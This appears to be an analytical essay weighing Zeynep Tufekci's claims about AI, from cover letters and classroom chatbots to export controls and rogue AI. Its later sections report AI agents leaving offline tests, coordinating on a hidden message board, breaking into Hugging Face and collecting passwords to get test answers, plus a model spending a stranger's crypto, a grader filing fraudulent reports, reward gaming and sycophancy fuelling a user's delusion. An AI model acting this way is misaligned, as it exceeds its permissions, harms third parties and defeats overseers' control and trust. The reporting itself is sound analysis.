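Tufekci supports the theory with two historical examples, one of which is the car. Early enthusiasts compared it with the horse and talked about speed and cleaner streets. That comparison could have taught them little about suburbs, traffic jams or climate change, which came from having millions of cars. The Tech quoted her as saying that cars "beat horses not because they were faster" but because they were so much easier to get. She thinks people who ask whether AI can beat a human at some test are making the same mistake as the early car enthusiasts.

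Tufekci uses the printing press as an example of how violent a transition can be. The Catholic Church welcomed it as a cheaper way to print indulgences, and Protestants then used it to attack the Church. In her abstract for the NeurIPS talk, she wrote that the wars of religion that followed killed a larger share of people than "all other major wars and pandemics since combined".

The first half of this story has good support. In a 2014 study of printing and the Reformation, the economist Jared Rubin found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Presses might have gone to cities already open to reform, so he used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, to separate the effect of printing from existing differences between cities.

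The claim about deaths is wrong for the world as a whole. Historians' estimates mostly run from 4.5 to 8 million for the Thirty Years' War and from 2 to 4 million for the French Wars of Religion. The highest figures add up to about 2 percent of the roughly 550 million people then alive, while the Second World War alone killed about 3 percent of the world's population. The comparison is closer within Europe, where 12 million deaths would have been a little over a tenth of the population, about the same share as the two world wars killed. But the claim covers everything "since", including the Napoleonic Wars and the 1918 influenza. It is plausible only for the German lands, which may have lost between 15 and 35 percent of their people in the Thirty Years' War.

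Printing didn't cause all of those deaths either. The Thirty Years' War began more than 160 years after Gutenberg's press, and Catholic France fought in it on the Protestant side. Printing did help break the Church's authority, which is enough for Tufekci's argument, but the history is a poor guide to how much damage AI will do or how quickly.

### What happened to cover letters

Economists have tested the cover letter example more thoroughly than any other part of the theory. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where workers bid for one-off tasks. They used a language model to score how closely each application addressed the job. Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had reason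 to value tailoring, because workers who tailored their applications were more likely to complete the job. After chatbots spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it stopped predicting who would finish.

Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then simulated removing written applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often, and average wages fell by 5 percent. The simulated employers could still see a worker's reviews and record, but they couldn't invent a new test, as real employers might. The figures are therefore better read as the effect of removing written applications without replacing them.

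Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied employers' actual behavior on the same site. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave its paying members a button that wrote a tailored letter. Across 5.8 million bids from January to September 2023, the link between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52 percent after the launch. Letters written without the button also lost value, by 36 percent, so other people's use of it hurt those who still wrote their own. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores on the site, whose link with callbacks rose by 22 percent.

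This is very close to what Tufekci predicted. She also expected a bad replacement, and a reputation score is one because it favours people who already have work over people trying to get some. Cui and colleagues found no detectable change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed in the five months after the launch, though they caution that the long-term effect may differ. Both studies cover a single website for short freelance jobs, where a bad hire costs little.

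### Learning with a chatbot

In schools, when work no longer proves effort, pupils may also stop making the effort, and so not learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes spent four 90-minute sessions on mathematics in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and a third with a version that gave hints based on teachers' input.

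The ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice grades by 48 percent, and the tutoring version raised them by 127 percent. When the researchers took the chatbots away, pupils who had used the ordinary one scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had never had a chatbot. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have concluded that the ordinary chatbot was helping, even though its users had learned the least of the three groups.

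A more recent trial points the other way. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, and let a random half use AI. Those allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher on another a week later. Most had asked the chatbot to explain things. The few who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but had lost that advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference between these groups is only suggestive.

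The students in that trial sat in a supervised room with a fixed time limit, so they couldn't use AI to finish early and leave, which is a large part of its appeal at home. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people in which those who had used AI did worse without it afterwards and gave up more readily. Together, the trials support Tufekci's 2022 advice fairly well. Chatbots that explain can help people learn, and teachers need to see some of the writing happen.

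### Twice as many papers at STOC

The Symposium on Theory of Computing, or STOC, is one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, and a paper there can help a young researcher get a job. A new proof used to show the committee both that the theorem was true and that the authors understood it. Because of AI, a correct proof no longer shows that the authors understood the theorem. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* (2026), people can now much more easily make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or knowing why anybody cares about it.

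STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. After the deadline on 2 November 2026, STOC's public list had 1,665 submissions, even though a new rule limited each author to five. The count doesn't measure how many of these papers AI wrote, but submissions to other conferences rose too. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year.

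The committee chose to let authors and reviewers use AI if they disclose it. STOC's call for papers requires every listed author to be human, and the papers are public and carry their authors' names. Authors also had until 16 November to upload a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one of them appears and explains the work, or STOC would treat the paper as withdrawn. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

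The video restores some of the lost friction, since an author who doesn't understand a proof will struggle to explain it for twenty minutes. But video is an odd choice of evidence a year after Tufekci wrote that it no longer proves anything. The rules forbid an AI-generated presenter, yet an author could still read out a script that a chatbot wrote. Live questions would be a better test but would take far more time, and just watching each video once would take around 700 hours, or seven for each of the committee's 99 members. Printing the authors' names also has a drawback, because a reviewer short of time may trust a famous name, and prestige is among the substitutes Tufekci warned about.

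STOC fits her account of how a signal fails better than it fits her account of the technology. She told the London audience that AI is "a useful toaster", and at MIT she dismissed benchmarks, saying "If they do better on the SAT, that is not the point." But chatbots had been writing fluent text at little cost since 2022, and STOC still received its usual 800 papers in 2025 and 2026. Submissions surged when models became good at proving theorems. Cover letters lost their value in 2023 because GPT-4 could already write a decent one. A signal seems to fail when AI gets good at the task behind it, so the benchmarks she dismisses are a reasonable way to guess which signal will fail next.

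### Were the old signals worth keeping?

Many academics think some of these signals deserved to go. Turner (2026), in *What Counts as Impact?*, calls counting published papers "always a flawed proxy" that generative AI has made much worse. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, repeats an old joke that deans can't read but can count, and says that well before AI, researchers were producing papers just good enough to be accepted.

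Better hiring methods also exist already. A group of theorists has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, along with any earlier ones, and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts replies that Europe solved this problem long ago, since many institutions there ask applicants for their three best papers and ignore the length of the list. Universities should already be reading candidates' work, and AI will have pushed them to do so if American departments adopt this practice.

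The cover letter is a harder case because it was unfair in one way but still informative. It rewarded people who write well, and Cui and colleagues found that the AI tool improved tailoring most for those who had previously done it worst. But in Galdin and Silbert's estimates, the letter was by far the best guide to a worker's ability, while everything else employers could see, including reputation, explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

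Adapting also takes time and money. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, an appeal to mathematicians, the doctoral student Harlev (2026) asks institutions to say now what work they will reward, because people are applying for jobs this year. FOCS, the other leading conference in theoretical computer science, is still surveying its members about what to change. The survey, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, is open until January 2027. Fortnow notes that recommendation letters, the usual fallback, often seem to be AI-written too.

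A university hiring someone for thirty years can justify the time it takes to read three of the candidate's papers and question them at a blackboard. On Freelancer.com, the average coding job in Galdin and Silbert's sample drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, with bids averaging a little over $140. No employer will interview 63 people for such a small job, so employers choose by star ratings, and a good programmer who has none yet may never hear back.

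## Existential risk, containment and who controls AI

Tufekci uses the phrase Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence to answer people who expect the turning point to come with AGI and see today's AI as a warm-up that is little cause for worry. In her February 2025 Times column, *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for*, she called this view "a convenient falsehood". She told readers to stop "fantasizing about how some future rogue AI could attack us" and to think about how companies and governments could use existing AI to entrench their power.

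Tufekci and her colleagues at Princeton's AI and Society Lab put the point more mildly in the lab's research summary. They grant that many of the risks people raise about superintelligence "deserve attention", but rank them below a more immediate worry about how chatbots make money. Tufekci argues that present harms should come first and that AI companies profit from talk of doom. She does not argue in either text that catastrophe is impossible.

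Many critics agree with her about the companies. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* points out that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are the ones building it. *For AI leaders Doom is a form of hype!* (Saka, 2026) responds to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Saka, a media scholar, accepts that such people are sincere, but objects to how their warnings affect markets and regulators and draw attention away from harms already under way.

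Doom may have dominated the conversation less than Tufekci thought. Nearly 10,000 people attended her NeurIPS lecture, according to the AI and Society Lab at Princeton, and Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that at least one of them thought her concerns were already familiar. By March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had moved on to using AI for work and children's parties. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company. Tufekci's latest column on AI appears to be the one of 30 June, three weeks before that disclosure, so her published views predate the best evidence on the subject.

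### The DeepSeek column

DeepSeek had just released a model that performed about as well as the best American ones, despite American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Tufekci thought those limits rested on a bad comparison with nuclear weapons. The United States had slowed the spread of the bomb by restricting enriched uranium, watching certain scientists and inspecting laboratories. But only a few specialists could have developed a bomb, whereas the core idea behind today's AI dates from the 1940s, and large data sets and fast graphics chips made it work. Anyone can also copy a finished AI model, while each bomb has to be built from steel and fissile material.

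Copying an AI model means copying its weights, the numbers that training produces. Training a model can be very expensive, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. OpenAI kept its weights secret and said that AI threatened humanity. Tufekci noted that the secrecy also protected the company's income. DeepSeek published its weights, and other companies were soon building on them.

She concluded that containment had always been a "self-serving fiction", which the industry had sold to out-of-touch leaders so that the government would hobble the industry's competitors. She wanted the country to prepare for AI to spread. For example, she argued that if AI endangers cybersecurity, the government should harden the country's networks, which would also protect them from ordinary hackers.

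### Could anyone have contained it?

Tufekci was right about finished models. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and the best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one index in early December. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web, the model still scored 81 percent on a hacking test, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor.

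Her example of a model on a USB stick that anyone can plug into a laptop applies only to small models. DeepSeek's full model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and needs a server full of expensive chips to run. More importantly, making new models is more like building nuclear weapons than she allowed. Unlike copying a model, it takes enormous data centres, which are few, easy to see and dependent on chips that a handful of companies make.

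DeepSeek is also an awkward example of export controls failing. It said it had trained on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the rules and the United States banned a year later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Controls can be worth having even if they only slow a rival down, because the delay gives other people time to fix their software before everyone has the same tools.

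The Commerce Department issued the main chip controls in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, and officials justified them mainly by pointing to China's military. That timing fits poorly with the charge that the industry foisted the controls on the government. Some AI companies later lobbied for tighter rules. Nvidia, which had the most sales to lose, lobbied against the controls, and its chief executive called them a failure in 2025.

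### Who leads now

Tufekci also wrote that America could not re-establish its dominance over the most advanced AI, because the technology, data and expertise had already spread around the world. So far this has not proved true. In November 2026, American companies made the top three models ranked by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

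Her list left out computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more power for the same work. Limits on selling chipmaking machines to China are one reason. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between the countries, and DeepSeek says that Huawei's newest chips already handle much of the traffic for one of its models. But the US still has a lead of some months, and the controls she called nonsense probably help to maintain it.

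### The case for worrying about rogue AI

The political scientist Yascha Mounk interviewed Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The argument starts with how engineers train a model. They strengthen whatever behaviour scores well instead of writing its aims into it, so the aims it ends up with may only resemble the ones they wanted. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and access, and harder once somebody has switched the system off. A system far more capable than people might therefore resist correction, and if it succeeded, people would not get a second try.

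Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, gave a shorter timetable in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported that he told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He reasoned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Any such date is a guess, but the claim about gaming can be tested, and OpenAI has published a good deal of evidence for it.

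In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models were supposed to work alone and offline, but they got onto the internet, coordinated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Some agents noted that their actions were probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part.

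By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most of them from May and June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described a model that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from an unnamed government website after the site blocked it. Another made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In October a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to file fraudulent reports on what it had found.

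The case with the largest political effect was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare statistics website in June. OpenAI revealed the breach only in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident unacceptable. In November his government said it would set up an AI safety regulator, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government also planned "significant penalties".

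### What the incidents show

These cases make it hard to call a rogue AI attack a fantasy, since AI agents attacked a real company without being told to. Tufekci's advice to harden networks has held up better than her dismissal of rogue AI as an attacker.

Extinction is a much bigger claim, and the incidents support only parts of the argument for it. One part is Christiano's point about grading. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident, and that the training had reinforced it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quoted, explained why: "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway." The incidents also included a small example of an aim leading to a search for power, when some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect passwords and access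 that might be useful to the group.

But the agents were trying to get a test answer, and they showed no sign of trying to survive or to rule anyone. They got in each other's way, and they kept working on Hugging Face for days after most of them had the answer because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would mark the test. When OpenAI retested with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack its systems fell more than a hundredfold. It also said that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, though it had improved that monitoring with hindsight.

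Sceptics blame the companies. Meta and Anthropic had similar break-ins, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traced to a contractor that had wrongly left the tests connected to the internet. In one, Meta had told a model to hack an invented company, and it hacked a real one with the same name. Newport's *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* calls the incidents side effects of reckless experiments and says ordinary safety procedures would prevent them. Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026) argues that the phrase "out of control" shifts responsibility from a company to its product and makes the product sound superhuman.

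Tufekci would probably agree, and the complaint is fair. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, and the people handling the problem in July didn't grasp what it meant. But careless companies make a loss of control more likely, so the complaint is no reason to worry less. Unlike an ordinary software mistake, agents can also look for another gap after engineers close the first one. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, and within days the agents were back online with a new message board.

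The idea that companies gain from such fears also needs some qualification. After July, OpenAI paused part of its training and held back its largest planned run, at what it called significant cost. In September, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reported, the company said the industry had not solved alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A company can say that partly to look responsible, but the admission has brought OpenAI new regulators and a damaged reputation.

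One academic version of the distraction argument has dated quickly. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) listed three things the extinction scenario requires and said nobody had observed any of them: AI that keeps improving itself, AI with its own strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. Nobody has yet seen a lethal case, but METR thought most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models probably came from AI helping with the research.

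### Chatbots that sell persuasion

Tufekci thinks the most urgent problem is the engagement model, which she also blamed for the faults of social media. According to the Princeton summary, chatbots will earn money from advertisements, shopping recommendations and sponsored answers. Companies would then tune them to keep people talking, and a few corporations would own a machine that gives advice, flattery and companionship to billions. Its powers of persuasion would go to "the highest bidder or strongest government".

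The prediction about advertising came true quickly. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to an opinion piece in the Miami Herald, within six weeks the ads were generating more than $100 million in annualised revenue from over 600 advertisers. That was well under 1 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the time, so the company still relied on subscriptions and business customers.

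OpenAI says that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Outsiders can't easily check either statement. In *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, Zoë Hitzig (2026) explained why she left her research job at OpenAI when it began testing ads. She expected the first ads to follow the company's rules, but worried that later ones might not because of the money involved.

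The evidence that chatbots can persuade is better than it ever was for targeted advertising. Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues had people discuss an election with a chatbot that favoured one candidate (*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Nature, 2025). In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of campaign advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points.

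In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain to find out what makes AI persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person made little difference, which again counts against Tufekci's older argument about targeting. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

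Someone who wanted to buy influence would find this useful, because the method works on almost anyone. However, the researchers paid people to have a political conversation, and somebody who asked ChatGPT for a recipe would probably notice if it brought up the election. There is no public evidence that a company has sold this kind of persuasion, but Grok suddenly started talking about South Africa in 2025, which shows that somebody inside a company can at least try it.

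Flattery was a problem before the advertisements and still is. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it praised users for almost anything. The company said it had given users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings too much weight in training. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reported that ChatGPT had drawn a user, Allan Brooks, into the delusion that he had made a world-changing discovery in mathematics. The researcher, Steven Adler, found that more than 85 percent of the chatbot's messages in a sample showed unwavering agreement.

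OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 people a week. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, but it shows how many vulnerable people a flattering chatbot can reach. Tufekci was right about the danger, but she defined its source too narrowly, because a company that sells no advertising still wants customers to like its product.

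### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Flattery and the attack on Hugging Face have much the same cause. In both cases, training rewarded something easy to measure, such as a thumbs-up or a passed test, instead of what the developers wanted. The Princeton summary says that debate about alignment "misses the big one", but alignment researchers had been writing about flattery for years. Learning to train a model that tells users unwelcome truths would also be progress on Christiano's problem.

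Hearing about extinction also doesn't seem to make people care less about other harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about it, and remained just as worried about bias and misinformation. The experiments didn't test whether the same is true of a parliament, which has limited time to pass laws. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, say they take long-term risks seriously, but think the attention paid to superintelligence has weakened the governance of existing AI. In Australia, by contrast, a rogue agent did more for ordinary regulation than years of warnings about present harms.

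Tufekci's fear that a few corporations will control AI is a good reason to publish model weights, so that other people can run and change the models, but the fear of losing control of AI is a good reason to withhold them. OpenAI ended the July attack by stopping its agents and locking away the weights of the model mainly responsible. If it had already published those weights, it could have stopped only its own copies.
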